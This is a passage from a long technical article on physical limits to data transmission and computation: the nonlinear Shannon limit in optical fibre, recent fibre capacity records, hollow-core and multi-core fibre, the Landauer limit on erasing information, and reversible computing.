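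| Change | Capacity (million bits per second) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Twice the power | 11.0 |
| Twice the bandwidth, same power | 17.9 |
| Twice the bandwidth and twice the power | 19.9 |
| Four parallel channels sharing the same power | 31.9 |

Capacity grows only logarithmically with power. It grows in proportion to bandwidth if power rises by the same factor, and more slowly if power stays fixed, because a wider band lets in more noise.

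Several antennas at each end of a link can create parallel channels in the same bandwidth. Signals take different paths between the antennas, and the receiver uses the differences to separate them. There cannot be more channels than antennas at either end, and there are fewer if the paths are too similar. In the strong-signal 5G measurements that Shafi and colleagues report, phones received three parallel streams much more often than four. Networks can also divide an area into smaller cells that reuse the same frequencies, although neighbouring cells then interfere with each other.

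The same measurements show that 5G cells run close to capacity once overheads are counted. In a typical setup, about a quarter of the time is unavailable for downloads and about a fifth of the rest goes to control signals, which leaves around 58% of the theoretical maximum for data. The 6G baseline largely keeps 5G's codes and signals but widens channels to 400 megahertz.

Telephone modems got past an apparent ceiling by changing the channel. The V.34 standard of 1994 used sophisticated coding and eventually reached 33.6 kilobits per second. Its 1998 successor used no error-correcting code but reached up to 56 kilobits per second by sending data directly over the telephone network's digital backbone. Optical fibre operators are also adding capacity through wider bands and parallel fibres, according to ISE Magazine's *In the Shadow of Shannon*.

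## Optical fibre and the nonlinear Shannon limit

Optical fibres are thin strands of glass that carry data as light. Shannon's capacity formula implies that more signal power always allows a higher data rate. But strong light in glass distorts the signals it carries, so with ordinary equipment the data rate peaks and then falls as power increases. Engineers call this peak the "nonlinear Shannon limit", but nobody has proved that higher rates are impossible, and the capacity of a glass fibre is unknown.

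### How light disturbs itself in glass

A fibre carries many wavelengths at once, each a separate channel. The glass scatters and absorbs some of the light, so long links need an amplifier every 80 kilometres or so, and each amplifier adds noise. Raising the power of every channel makes this noise weaker relative to the signal.

But the refractive index of glass, which determines how fast light travels through it, depends on the light's intensity *I*:

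$$n = n_0 + n_2 I$$

In the Kerr effect, a bright pulse slightly slows both itself and any other light in the same stretch of glass, which shifts the phase of the waves. Modern systems encode data partly in the phase, so these shifts cause errors at the receiver. The effect is weak, but it builds up over hundreds of kilometres.

A channel can distort itself, other channels can shift its phase, and several channels can mix to create unwanted light at its wavelength. A receiver can in principle undo the distortion a channel causes to itself, but it usually can't undo the rest because it doesn't have access to the data on the other channels.

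Three light waves combine to produce each disturbance, so the disturbance's power grows as the cube of the signal power. If every channel has power *P*, the amplifiers add noise *N* and *η* measures the strength of the Kerr effect, then

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{P}{N + \eta P^3}$$

*Communication networks beyond the capacity crunch* (Ellis, Mac Suibhne and colleagues, 2016) gives a fuller version with small corrections. The signal-to-noise ratio is highest when *ηP*³ = *N*/2, where the total noise is 1.5*N*. Doubling the power from there multiplies the Kerr disturbance by eight and raises the total noise to 5*N*, so the ratio falls by 40%. *Beyond Silica Assumptions* (Saber and Jiang, 2026) reports that the best power is typically 1–1.6 milliwatts for a channel 50 gigahertz wide.

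### The Mitra–Stark model

In *Nonlinear limits to the information capacity of optical fiber communications* (2001), the Bell Labs physicists Mitra and Stark made what they believed was the first systematic estimate of how the Kerr effect changes a fibre's capacity. They considered only the phase shifts that channels cause in one another. They left out self-distortion because a system could in principle correct it, and mixing between channels because the difference in speed between wavelengths largely suppresses it.

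To a receiver that knows nothing about the other channels, their combined intensity looks like a random fluctuation in the glass. Mitra and Stark calculated how much of the signal survives this fluctuation in recognizable form. In bits per second per hertz, their result for each channel is

$$C = \log_2\left(1 + \frac{e^{-(I/I_0)^2}\, I}{I_n + \left(1 - e^{-(I/I_0)^2}\right) I}\right)$$

Here *I* is the channel's power and *I*ₙ is the amplifier noise. The exponential is the share of the signal that survives, and the rest of the signal becomes noise. At low power this extra noise is about *I*³/*I*₀², so the formula contains the same cubic growth as the simpler one. The Kerr effect becomes severe around the power *I*₀:

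$$I_0 = \sqrt{\frac{B D\, \Delta\lambda}{2\gamma^2 \ln(n_c/2)\, L_{\text{eff}}}}$$

The fibre carries *n*꜀ channels, each with bandwidth *B*, spaced Δ*λ* apart in wavelength. The dispersion, *D*, measures how much the speed of light in the fibre varies with wavelength, and *γ* measures the strength of the Kerr effect. The effective length, *L*_eff, is shorter than the real length because the light is strong only in the first part of the fibre after each amplifier. More dispersion helps because the channels then pass each other faster and have less time to interact.

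Mitra and Stark obtained an *I*₀ of 32 milliwatts for 100 channels of 40 gigahertz, spaced one nanometre apart, with an effective length of 100 kilometres. The table applies their formula to this example, assuming amplifier noise of 0.005 milliwatts per channel. The last column shows what the capacity would be without the Kerr effect.

| Power per channel | Mitra–Stark formula | Without the Kerr effect |
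|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mW | 4.4 bits/s/Hz | 4.4 bits/s/Hz |
| 1 mW | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| 1.4 mW | 7.5 (peak) | 8.1 |
| 10 mW | 3.4 | 11.0 |
| 32 mW | 0.7 | 12.6 |

The Kerr effect reduces capacity only slightly up to the peak, but beyond it, more power lowers capacity. The best power is (*I*₀²*I*ₙ/2)^(1/3), far below *I*₀. If engineers readjust the power for each distance, peak capacity falls only logarithmically as the link gets longer.

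Mitra and Stark also gave a capacity of about 330 terabits per second for a fibre with no Kerr effect. Glass is transparent enough for long links over a range of about 50 terahertz, and Shannon's formula gives about 6.6 bits per second per hertz when the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise (50 terahertz × 6.6 = 330 terabits per second). They chose the ratio of 100 as an example, and used the result to introduce the question of how the Kerr effect changes it.

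### Why the peak is only a lower bound

Mitra and Stark could not calculate the fibre's true capacity, so they calculated the rate a particular system could achieve. Its sender uses a signal with a Gaussian distribution, which may not be the best choice for fibre, and its receiver treats the disturbance as Gaussian noise. The true capacity must be at least as high as this rate. They argued that the capacity would also peak and decline, but did not prove it.

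A better receiver raises the peak. Dar, Shtaif and Feder (2013), in *New Bounds on the Capacity of Fiber-Optics Communications*, pointed out that much of the disturbance changes slowly. Neighbouring symbols in a channel meet almost the same pulses from other channels, so their phases shift by almost the same amount. In a 1,000-kilometre link, the shift stays nearly constant for about 100 symbols, so a receiver can estimate it from a group of symbols and subtract it.

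Dar and colleagues simulated five channels over 500, 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres, using the same fibre and amplifiers as an earlier, widely cited capacity estimate. Removing the slow phase shifts raised the estimated peak capacity by about 0.7 bits per second per hertz, equivalent to nearly doubling the distance a signal could travel at a given rate. Because the fibre's physics was the same in both estimates, the earlier peak must have been a limit for receivers that treat the entire disturbance as noise, rather than one set by the fibre alone.

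The term "nonlinear Shannon capacity" is contentious. In Fibre Systems' *Harnessing the nonlinear communication regime*, Polina Bayvel of University College London calls it a misnomer. She argues that a model which treats the nonlinear disturbance as random noise assumes it can't be corrected, although engineers already correct part of it. One method, digital back-propagation, calculates the received signal's journey through the fibre in reverse. It can't undo the interaction between the signal and the amplifier noise, because that noise is unpredictable. Marco Secondini of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa says in the same article that the ultimate limit is unknown.

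### The proven upper bound

Kramer, Yousefi and Kschischang (2015) proved in *Upper Bound on the Capacity of a Cascade of Nonlinear and Noisy Channels* that the spectral efficiency of a standard model of fibre is at most log₂(1 + SNR), counting only amplifier noise. This bound is the capacity the fibre would have without the Kerr effect.

Their proof divides the fibre into many short steps. In each step, the Kerr effect rotates the signal's phase by an angle that depends on its intensity, dispersion spreads the pulses out, and amplification adds a little noise. The first two operations preserve both the signal's energy and its entropy. The Kerr rotation, for example, is like twisting a picture around its centre by an angle that depends on the distance from the centre, which distorts the picture but preserves the area of every region.

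Because energy is preserved, the received power is the signal power plus the noise power, which limits the entropy of the received signal. Even when the transmitted signal is known exactly, the received signal still has at least as much entropy as the amplifier noise alone. The information transmitted is the difference between these two entropies, so it is at most log₂(1 + SNR).

Yousefi, Kramer and Kschischang (2015), in *Upper Bound on the Capacity of the Nonlinear Schrödinger Channel*, derived the same bound from general properties of energy-preserving systems. Some researchers had speculated that a system could exploit the Kerr effect to exceed the capacity of a fibre without it. The bound rules this out within the model, so engineers can at best avoid the penalty at high power.

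The Kerr effect can widen the range of frequencies a signal occupies, so its spectral efficiency depends on where along the fibre one measures the bandwidth. Kramer and colleagues used the bandwidth at its widest point, because neighbouring channels must avoid all the frequencies the signal occupies. Dividing by the narrower bandwidth at the input could give a spectral efficiency above the bound of log₂(1 + SNR), although the limit on total bits per second would still hold.

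In the example above, the true capacity at 10 milliwatts per channel therefore lies between 7.5 and 11.0 bits per second per hertz. The lower bound is 7.5 rather than 3.4 because a sender allowed 10 milliwatts can choose to use only 1.4. Nobody knows whether the upper bound is tight.

### How much better compensation could gain

Even if engineers could remove the Kerr disturbance completely, the gain might be modest. Lavery, Maher and colleagues (2015), in *Why compensating fibre nonlinearity will never meet capacity demands*, agree that the nonlinear limit is not fundamental. Bayvel is one of the paper's authors. They calculated a higher limit from the fact that light arrives in photons, whose random arrival adds noise in any conventional receiver:

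$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{P}{h\nu B}\right)$$

Here *hν* is the energy of one photon, and *B* is twice the optical bandwidth because light has two independent polarizations that can each carry data. The formula describes an extremely short fibre with no amplifier noise or Kerr effect.

Lavery and colleagues compared this limit with a 2012 experiment that sent 102.3 terabits per second over 240 kilometres, using 11.2 terahertz of bandwidth and 34 milliwatts of light. The limit for the same power and bandwidth is less than three times that rate. Widening the band to 15 terahertz raises the limit to 393 terabits per second. From there, each doubling of power adds only about 30 terabits per second.

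With 15 terahertz of bandwidth, reaching one petabit (1,000 terabits) per second would take tens of kilowatts of light, but Ellis and colleagues say that a few tens of watts destroy a typical fibre. With the full 50 terahertz, about 10 milliwatts would be enough. Reaching ten petabits per second in that bandwidth would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ watts, about a twentieth of the Sun's output. Lavery and colleagues therefore regard one petabit per second as a practical ceiling for a single-core glass fibre, and recommend wider bands and parallel paths.

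A twofold or threefold gain would still be valuable to the owner of an undersea cable. Alex Alvarado of Eindhoven University of Technology told Fibre Systems that systems designed for strong Kerr effects might double existing rates, but warned that the computing needed to correct the distortion can use far more power than the extra optical power it permits. Correcting the distortion optically avoids much of this computing but requires new devices along the route. In one test between London and Southampton, such a device allowed only about 1 decibel more power per channel.

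### The capacity crunch

Around 2010, researchers began to warn of a "capacity crunch". Demand for data was growing by about 40% a year, and for decades the industry had met it mainly by putting more data through each fibre. If a fibre had a maximum capacity, operators would eventually have to install more fibres, and the cost and energy per bit would fall more slowly.

The organizers of a 2015 Royal Society meeting on the capacity crunch were sure it would come but did not know when. They did not expect networks to collapse. Ellis and colleagues predicted that the industry would turn to parallel paths, at first probably by adding more ordinary fibres. They noted that hollow fibres could change the outlook if their attenuation, the rate at which light fades along the fibre, fell to the level of glass.

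Progress with single-core fibre was slow by earlier standards. The data rate rose from 102 terabits per second in the 2012 experiment to 450 in 2026, a factor of 4.4 in 14 years, or about 11% a year. Demand growing at 40% a year would have increased about 110-fold over the same period. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different distances, but it supports the forecast that single fibres would fall behind demand.

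### Records from wider bands

Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) and its partners set many of the recent records. NICT's *都市の既設光通信インフラで毎秒 450テラビット伝送の世界記録を実証* (2026) lists the data rates and bandwidths below. Dividing each data rate by its bandwidth gives the spectral efficiency, summed over both polarizations.

| Year | Data rate | Bandwidth | Spectral efficiency |
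|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 256 Tb/s | 19.6 THz | 13.1 bits/s/Hz |
| 2023 | 321 Tb/s | 27.8 THz | 11.5 |
| 2024 | 402 Tb/s | 37.6 THz | 10.7 |
| 2025 | 430 Tb/s | 30.1 THz | 14.3 |
| 2026 | 450 Tb/s | 42.4 THz | 10.6 |

Between 2022 and 2026 the data rate rose by 76% and the bandwidth by 116%, so all of the growth came from bandwidth, and spectral efficiency fell by about a fifth. The new bands are harder to use because glass is less transparent there and their amplifiers are less mature.

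The 2025 result is an exception because it used more than one path. NICT's *Novel Transmission Technique Enables World Record 430 Tb/s* (2025) reports that the fibre had a slightly wider core than usual, so light at the shortest wavelengths could travel through it in three different patterns, called modes, each carrying its own data.

The 2026 record used fibre already installed under London. According to NICT's *World Record* (2026), the signal travelled 39 kilometres, from UCL to a data centre in Docklands and back. Installed fibre is harder to use than laboratory fibre because connectors, splices and old repairs weaken the light. The system had 1,273 channels and needed amplifiers containing bismuth, thulium and erbium to cover all the bands. Commercial systems use at most about 10 terahertz of bandwidth.

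These headline rates assume an ideal error-correcting code. For the 2024 record, NICT's *World Record 402 Tb/s Transmission in a Standard Commercially Available Optical Fiber* also reports the rate after decoding with standard codes, which was 378 terabits per second, 6% less. The experiments also used filtered noise in place of some channels, so the fibre did not carry the full 402 or 450 terabits per second of data at once.

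The last three records exceed Mitra and Stark's 330 terabits per second, but they don't refute the model. That figure was an example that assumed one polarization, a particular signal-to-noise ratio and a fibre without the Kerr effect. With two polarizations and 42.4 terahertz of bandwidth, the same calculation gives about 560 terabits per second, more than the 2026 record. The model's estimate with the Kerr effect is a lower bound, so a higher rate doesn't contradict it.

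Other quoted limits depend on conditions that are easy to miss. In 2024, NICT put the limit of standard fibre at about 100 terabits per second, but only for the two bands in commercial use. When it announced a multi-core record in 2025, it gave the limit as about 250 without naming a bandwidth or distance, although it had already sent 402 through 50 kilometres of standard fibre.

Glass fibre has little unused bandwidth left. Extending the 2026 system from 42.4 to 50 terahertz at the same spectral efficiency would raise its data rate only to about 530 terabits per second.

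### Multi-core fibre

Parallel paths avoid this constraint. A multi-core fibre has several light-carrying cores inside one strand of glass. Light leaks between cores that are too close together. Designers either space the cores out, which limits how many fit, or let the signals mix and separate them at the receiver. The second method resembles using several antennas on a radio link.

NICT's *World Record Achieved in Transmission Capacity and Distance* describes a fibre with 19 closely packed cores and an outer diameter of 0.125 millimetres, the same as ordinary fibre. In 2025 it carried 1.02 petabits per second over 1,808 kilometres, with the signals travelling 21 times round an 86-kilometre loop. An earlier 19-core fibre had carried 1.7 petabits per second, but over only 63.5 kilometres.

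The high total in the 2025 experiment came from using 19 cores, each carrying about 54 terabits per second, which is not unusually fast for a single core. Multi-core fibre saves space in crowded ducts and cables, but it saves less energy because every core's signal still needs amplification and processing.

### Hollow-core fibre

Hollow-core fibre avoids most of the Kerr effect because more than 99% of the light's power travels through air. Thin glass tubes surround the hollow core, and their walls, about half a micrometre thick, reflect light back into it.

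This design also avoids a limit on attenuation. In solid glass, tiny irregularities scatter short wavelengths and the material absorbs long ones, which leaves a minimum of about 0.14 decibels per kilometre. The lowest attenuation achieved in solid fibre fell only from 0.154 in 1985 to 0.1396 in 2024. Petrovich, Numkam Fokoua and colleagues, in *Broadband optical fibre with an attenuation lower than 0.1 decibel per kilometre*, measured 0.091 in a 15-kilometre hollow fibre. After 100 kilometres, about 12% of the light would remain, compared with 4% in the best solid fibre. The minimum for glass is thus a conditional limit that applies only while the light travels through glass.

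Some reports give an even lower loss of about 0.05 decibels per kilometre. *Design of Angular-offset Interstitial-Tube-Assisted Hollow-Core Fibers with Ultrahigh Mode Purity* (2026) cites one of them, a 2025 conference paper by Xiong and colleagues whose title gives 0.052 for a 40-kilometre fibre and 0.076 for an 83-kilometre one.

Low loss is hard to measure in short fibres. Petrovich and colleagues tested one 4-kilometre fibre in several ways and got results from 0.055 to 0.11 decibels per kilometre. At 0.055, the whole fibre weakens the light by 0.23 decibels, so an error of 0.2 decibels at the connections would nearly double the result. Over 40 kilometres, the same error would change the result by 0.005 decibels per kilometre. The length makes the 0.052 figure more credible, but the higher value for the longer fibre suggests that manufacturers can't yet reproduce it consistently.

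Later papers report similar minimum losses. *Protection Switching in Hybrid Hollow-Core and Single-Mode Fiber Networks* (2026) gives 0.04 decibels per kilometre as the lowest value so far. *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (2026) also gives a minimum of 0.040, but lists 0.091 as the lowest average and 0.10–0.15 for fibre in production. Petrovich and colleagues calculate that wider cores could reduce the loss to 0.018, although such fibres would be stiffer and tolerate only gentle bends.

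The Kerr effect is also far weaker. Saber and Jiang put its coefficient *γ* at about 0.0005 per watt per kilometre, about 2,600 times lower than the 1.3 in ordinary fibre. In the Mitra–Stark formula, *I*₀ would rise by the same factor if nothing else changed, and the best power would rise about 190-fold. In the earlier example, the best power would be about 0.26 watts per channel, or 26 watts for all 100 channels. Demonstrations have used amplifiers that deliver 1–3 watts in total, so the amplifiers limit the power before the Kerr effect does.

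Shannon's limit still applies to hollow fibre, and other problems become more important:

- **Interference between modes.** A little light travels in slower modes and then returns to the main one as a delayed echo. More signal power doesn't help, because the echo grows in proportion. If the echoes add one-millionth of the signal's power per kilometre, they reach 0.7% after 6,660 kilometres, which caps the signal-to-noise ratio at about 150.
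- **Gas in the core.** Traces of carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb narrow bands of light. The strongest bands lose up to 0.5 decibels per kilometre, enough to make some channels unusable on long links.
- **Connections to ordinary fibre.** An untreated boundary between air and glass reflects about 3.5% of the light, which wastes power and creates more echoes.

Some experiments have kept these problems small enough for very long links. One covered 6,660 kilometres with fewer than 30 amplifier stations, where a conventional system would need about 100. A separate experiment sent about 550 terabits per second through 10.9 kilometres of hollow fibre, which is more than NICT's 450 but counts data travelling in both directions.

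Saber and Jiang expect the cost of connections and the difficulty of making uniform fibre to determine where operators adopt it first. They also warn that transmitters and receivers add noise, which gets worse at high symbol rates. On some links this noise, rather than the fibre, will limit the data rate.

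## The Landauer limit on erasing information

The Landauer limit is the minimum heat, on average, that a computer releases when it erases one bit of data. It equals *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published the argument for this limit in 1961. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, far less than present chips use per operation. A computer that erased nothing could in principle avoid the limit.

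### Logically irreversible operations

An operation is logically irreversible if its output does not determine its input. An AND gate is an example:

| Inputs | Output |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 |

When a two-input logic gate such as AND outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs. If the inputs are random, they have an entropy of 2 bits and the output has only 0.81, so the gate loses about 1.19 bits of information unless the circuit keeps a copy of the inputs. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information.

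Resetting a memory to 0 is the simplest irreversible operation, because afterwards nobody can tell from the memory whether it held a 0 or a 1. *The Physical Limits of Computing* (Frank, 2002) explains why this releases heat. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states of a closed system into the same state. Since the memory ends up the same in both cases, something else must differ, and in practice that is the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat.

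### Deriving the limit from a particle in a box

Suppose a memory consists of a box containing a single gas particle, with a removable partition in the middle. A particle on the left means 0 and a particle on the right means 1. The box is in contact with surroundings at temperature *T*. The following steps reset the memory to 0 wherever the particle starts:

1. Remove the partition, so that the particle can move through the whole volume *V*.
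2. Push a piston slowly from the right-hand wall to the middle.
3. Put the partition back and withdraw the piston.

The particle keeps hitting the piston. By the gas law for one particle, its average pressure is *kT* divided by the volume *v* available to it, so the work needed is

$$W = \int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{kT}{v}\,dv = kT \ln 2$$

The particle's average energy depends only on the temperature, which has not changed. All the work has therefore gone into the surroundings as heat.

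If the second law of thermodynamics holds, no procedure can reset a one-bit memory while releasing less than *kT* ln 2 of heat on average, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the general argument. A memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of *k* ln 2, and resetting it reduces that entropy to zero. The surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses, so they must absorb at least *kT* ln 2 of heat.

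The argument applies only if the procedure can't use information about the particle's position. If a record elsewhere shows that the particle is on the right, two pistons can slide it to the left without compressing it, which takes no work if they move slowly enough. But the record still holds a bit that must eventually be erased.

At 300 kelvin (27°C), the limit of *kT* ln 2 per erased bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, so a 100-watt computer could erase at most 3.5 × 10²² bits per second.

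The limit is proportional to temperature, so at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, it is about a quarter as high as at room temperature. Cooling a computer in a warm room doesn't reduce the total energy needed, because a refrigerator has to move the heat back out. Even one working at the Carnot limit would use enough energy to bring the total back to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

### Experimental tests

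The heat involved is so small that nobody tested the limit directly for about fifty years, until Bérut and colleagues reported the first test in 2012. They used a glass bead two micrometres wide in water as the memory. A laser that attracted the bead switched between two points about a micrometre apart 10,000 times a second, creating two wells with a barrier between them. The left well stood for 0 and the right for 1. At high laser power the barrier was more than 8*kT* high, and the bead would typically have stayed in its well for about 3,000 seconds.

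To erase the bit, the researchers dimmed the laser until the barrier was about 2.2 *kT* high, low enough for the water's random motion to carry the bead across it within about ten seconds. They then moved the water cell sideways, so that drag pushed the bead towards the left well, and raised the barrier again. They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times, starting half the runs in each well. They used the bead's recorded path and the known drag force to calculate the heat released.

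The average heat fell as the erasure took longer. A curve fitted to the results levelled off at 0.72*kT*, close to the predicted 0.693*kT*. Each measurement was uncertain by about 0.15*kT*, so the close match is partly luck. The researchers also averaged only the runs in which the bead ended up on the left, and excluded the heat from changing the barrier, which was about a tenth of the limit in simulations.

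The theoretical minimum is lower when erasure is less reliable. When a weak push erased the bit in only about 80% of runs, the minimum was 0.19*kT*, and the measured average over all runs was 0.26*kT*.

In some runs, the bead released less heat than the limit or even absorbed heat from the water. *Memory erasure in small systems* (Dillenschneider and Lutz, 2008) had predicted that random fluctuations would sometimes let a single erasure release less heat than *kT* ln 2. The limit therefore applies to the average over many erasures.

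Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer controlled a bead more precisely in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014). Their apparatus tracked the bead and repeatedly applied the force it would have felt in a double well, so they could choose the shape of the wells freely. They confirmed the limit for full erasure.

Other experiments used very different memories. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) cites tests with nanomagnets, superconducting circuits and a tiny mechanical oscillator. Frank's *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test on a single atom and an experiment that moved charge through a resistor. When the charge transfer erased no information, it released much less energy than *kT* ln 2. This supports the claim that the limit applies to erasing a bit rather than to handling one in any way.

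Erasure alone can take less work than the limit of *kT* ln 2 if the two states occupy unequal volumes. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reports an experiment with two unequal wells in which this happened. In the box model, if the 0 side takes up three-quarters of the box, the piston has to reduce the particle's volume by only a quarter, which takes *kT* ln(4/3), or 0.29*kT*. But writing a 1 then means squeezing the particle into a space one-third as large, which takes 1.10*kT*. If half of the stored bits are 1s, writing and erasing together take an average of 0.84*kT* per bit, which is above the limit.

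### The extra cost of fast erasure

The bound is tight only for very slow erasure. For the glass bead, Bérut and colleagues found that the average heat for an erasure lasting *τ* seconds was approximately

$$Q = kT\left(\ln 2 + \frac{8.15}{\tau}\right)$$

| Duration | Average heat | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2.32*kT* | 3.3 |
| 10 seconds | 1.51*kT* | 2.2 |
| 20 seconds | 1.10*kT* | 1.6 |
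| 30 seconds | 0.96*kT* | 1.4 |

The extra heat comes from drag, which is proportional to speed. Moving the bead the same distance in half the time therefore takes twice the force and wastes twice the energy. If the formula held for longer durations, getting within 1% of the limit would take about 20 minutes.

In many slow processes, the extra heat is inversely proportional to the time taken, but the constant, 8.15 seconds here, depends on the device. A small memory with little friction can work much faster than a bead in water, which is one reason researchers have turned to mechanical oscillators.

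### Bennett's reversible computing

Landauer realized that a computer could avoid erasure by keeping a record of every step, but thought this impractical because the record would soon fill the memory. In 1973 his IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear the record without erasing it. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns every other bit to its starting value.

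This requires reversible versions of ordinary gates. A reversible AND gate acts on three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*. It leaves *a* and *b* unchanged and flips *c* only if both are 1. If *c* starts as 0, it ends as *a* AND *b*, and applying the gate again returns *c* to 0.

For example, a computer can check whether three bits are all 1 without erasing any information. It stores the AND of the first two bits in a spare bit, then stores the AND of that bit and the third input in another spare bit. Repeating the first step returns the first spare bit to 0. The calculation takes three steps instead of two.

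For a long calculation, Bennett's 1973 method takes about twice as many steps as usual and needs room for the whole record. In 1989 he published a version that needs much less memory. It divides the calculation into segments, saves the computer's state at checkpoints and clears earlier checkpoints by running segments backwards. The table gives the cost of a calculation with 1,024 segments, which an ordinary computer would run once each:

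| Most checkpoints stored at once | Segments run, forwards or backwards |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2,047 |
| 63 | 3,969 |
| 11 | 59,049 |

### Slow switching and reversible chips

Reversible logic saves little energy in ordinary circuits, because they waste far more than *kT* ln 2 each time they switch. A chip represents a 1 as charge on a small capacitance *C* at voltage *V*. Charging it suddenly from the power supply turns ½*CV*² of energy into heat, and discharging it suddenly turns the same amount into heat.

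Adiabatic circuits raise and lower the voltage gradually instead. If charging through a resistance *R* takes a time *τ* much longer than *RC*, the current is about *CV*/*τ* and the heat is

$$Q \approx \left(\frac{CV}{\tau}\right)^2 R\,\tau = \frac{RC}{\tau}\,CV^2$$

With *τ* equal to 100*RC*, charging wastes 1% of *CV*² instead of 50%. Taking twice as long halves the heat, as with the bead. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for reversible circuits, explains that gradual switching also depends on reversible logic. Charge can return to the supply only along a conducting path, which exists only if the circuit undoes the computation that put the charge there.

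A slow chip can still be useful for work that divides into parallel parts, as much AI computation does. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes a 2022 analysis by Hannah Earley, then at Cambridge, of how a reversible computer's heat depends on its speed. Two chips at half speed do as much work as one at full speed, and if each operation gives off half the heat, they use half the energy. But this requires twice as many chips, and because transistors leak current even when they aren't switching, running more slowly stops saving energy beyond some point.

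Frank and colleagues at MIT built reversible chips between 1996 and 1999, including a 12-bit processor. The chips showed that such designs were feasible but did not lead to commercial products. Earley co-founded Vaire Computing, where Frank also works. In August 2025 the company tested a chip called Ice River, which used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank says it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recovers energy. Earley told eeNews Europe that the circuits, simple shift registers and adders, were deliberately unoptimized (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*).

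Simulations suggest larger savings are possible. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) found that small adiabatic circuits could use as little as about a fifth of the energy of conventional ones when run at lower frequencies. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) modelled a superconducting circuit that recycled about 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, though superconducting circuits also need refrigeration. All these savings come from reducing ordinary electrical waste, so none shows a computer operating below the Landauer limit.

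### Norton's objections and the replies

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, has argued for years that the theory behind the limit is unsound. His most serious objection is that the theory neglects thermal fluctuations. A perfectly reversible process has no net push in either direction, so at the scale of molecules, random motion would keep undoing it. In *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation* (2013), Norton concluded that such processes cannot be completed.

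In *Too Good to Be True*, Norton (2026) calculates how much entropy a step must create to overcome the fluctuations. A step that ends in the desired state with probability *W*₂ and slips back with probability *W*₁ must create entropy of at least *k* ln(*W*₂/*W*₁). That is 2.9*k* for 95% reliability and 6.9*k* for 99.9%, compared with 0.69*k* for erasing a bit. The minimum applies to every separate step, whether or not it erases anything, so on this view reversible computers must also create a minimum amount of entropy.

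Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin’ All Over*, replied with a proof that allows for fluctuations of any size. It concerns average heat, which can come as close as desired to the reversible value if the process is slow enough, even when individual runs vary widely. For a procedure that resets two distinguishable states to the same state, Myrvold proved that the entropy created in the two cases, *δ*₁ and *δ*₂, must satisfy

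$$e^{-\delta_1/k} + e^{-\delta_2/k} \le 1$$

Erasing a 0 and erasing a 1 can each create *k* ln 2 of entropy. A procedure that creates only 0.1*k* when the memory holds a 0 must create at least 2.35*k* when it holds a 1, so favouring one state raises the average.

In 2023 the two philosophers published a joint note, *On Norton’s “…Shook…” and Myrvold’s “Shakin’ …”*, which calls their analyses compatible. Myrvold leaves out the equipment that produces the fields and moving walls controlling the memory, while Norton asks what it takes to make each step finish. Like Myrvold's proof, the bead experiment leaves out the control equipment. Its laser emitted about 0.3 joules during a 20-second erasure, roughly 10²⁰ times the Landauer limit, and none of that counted as heat from erasure. The experiments therefore support the limit for the memory itself but do not show that a complete machine could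 approach it.

The entropy increase Norton attributes to each step also depends on what counts as a step. Bennett imagined a "Brownian computer" whose parts drift randomly backwards and forwards through a calculation until they fall into a trap at the end. Norton says this is irreversible, like a gas expanding freely into a larger space. But when a particle spreads over a million equal spaces, its entropy rises by only *k* ln 1,000,000, or about 14*k*. Even with a few *k* more for the trap, the total is far less than *k* ln 2 for each of a million steps. The computer would be slow, though, because random drift takes on the order of a trillion moves to cover a million steps.

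Another objection is that thermodynamic entropy should not be derived from uncertainty about a stored bit (Norton 2011, *Waiting for Landauer*). A gas particle in an open box moves between the two sides, but a stored bit stays where it is, and the 50% probability assigned to each value describes only someone's ignorance of the bit. As evidence, Norton (2026) points out that standard erasure procedures raise the entropy of the surroundings by *k* ln 2 per bit even when the stored bits are mostly 0s and their information entropy is lower.

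In the idealized box, however, a different procedure takes less work. Suppose 90% of the stored bits are 0s. Before removing the partition, the operator slowly moves it until the left side takes up 90% of the box. This yields 0.37*kT* of work on average, because the particle is usually on the left and pushes the partition along. Removing the partition and compressing the particle into the left half takes 0.69*kT*, so the net work required is 0.33*kT*, exactly the amount calculated from the information entropy. The procedure relies on nearly reversible steps, so the dispute is again about fluctuations.

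Norton also argues that the principle is either a consequence of the second law, and so nothing new, or an additional claim without independent support. *Landauer Defended* (Ladyman and Robertson, 2013) defends a proof that derives the limit from the second law by showing that a machine that broke the limit could be used to break the second law. Whether the principle is new makes little difference to engineers, since the limit holds either way. But if Norton is right about fluctuations, the true minimum for a working computer is higher than *kT* ln 2, and reversible logic can't remove it.

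### Limits on speed and storage

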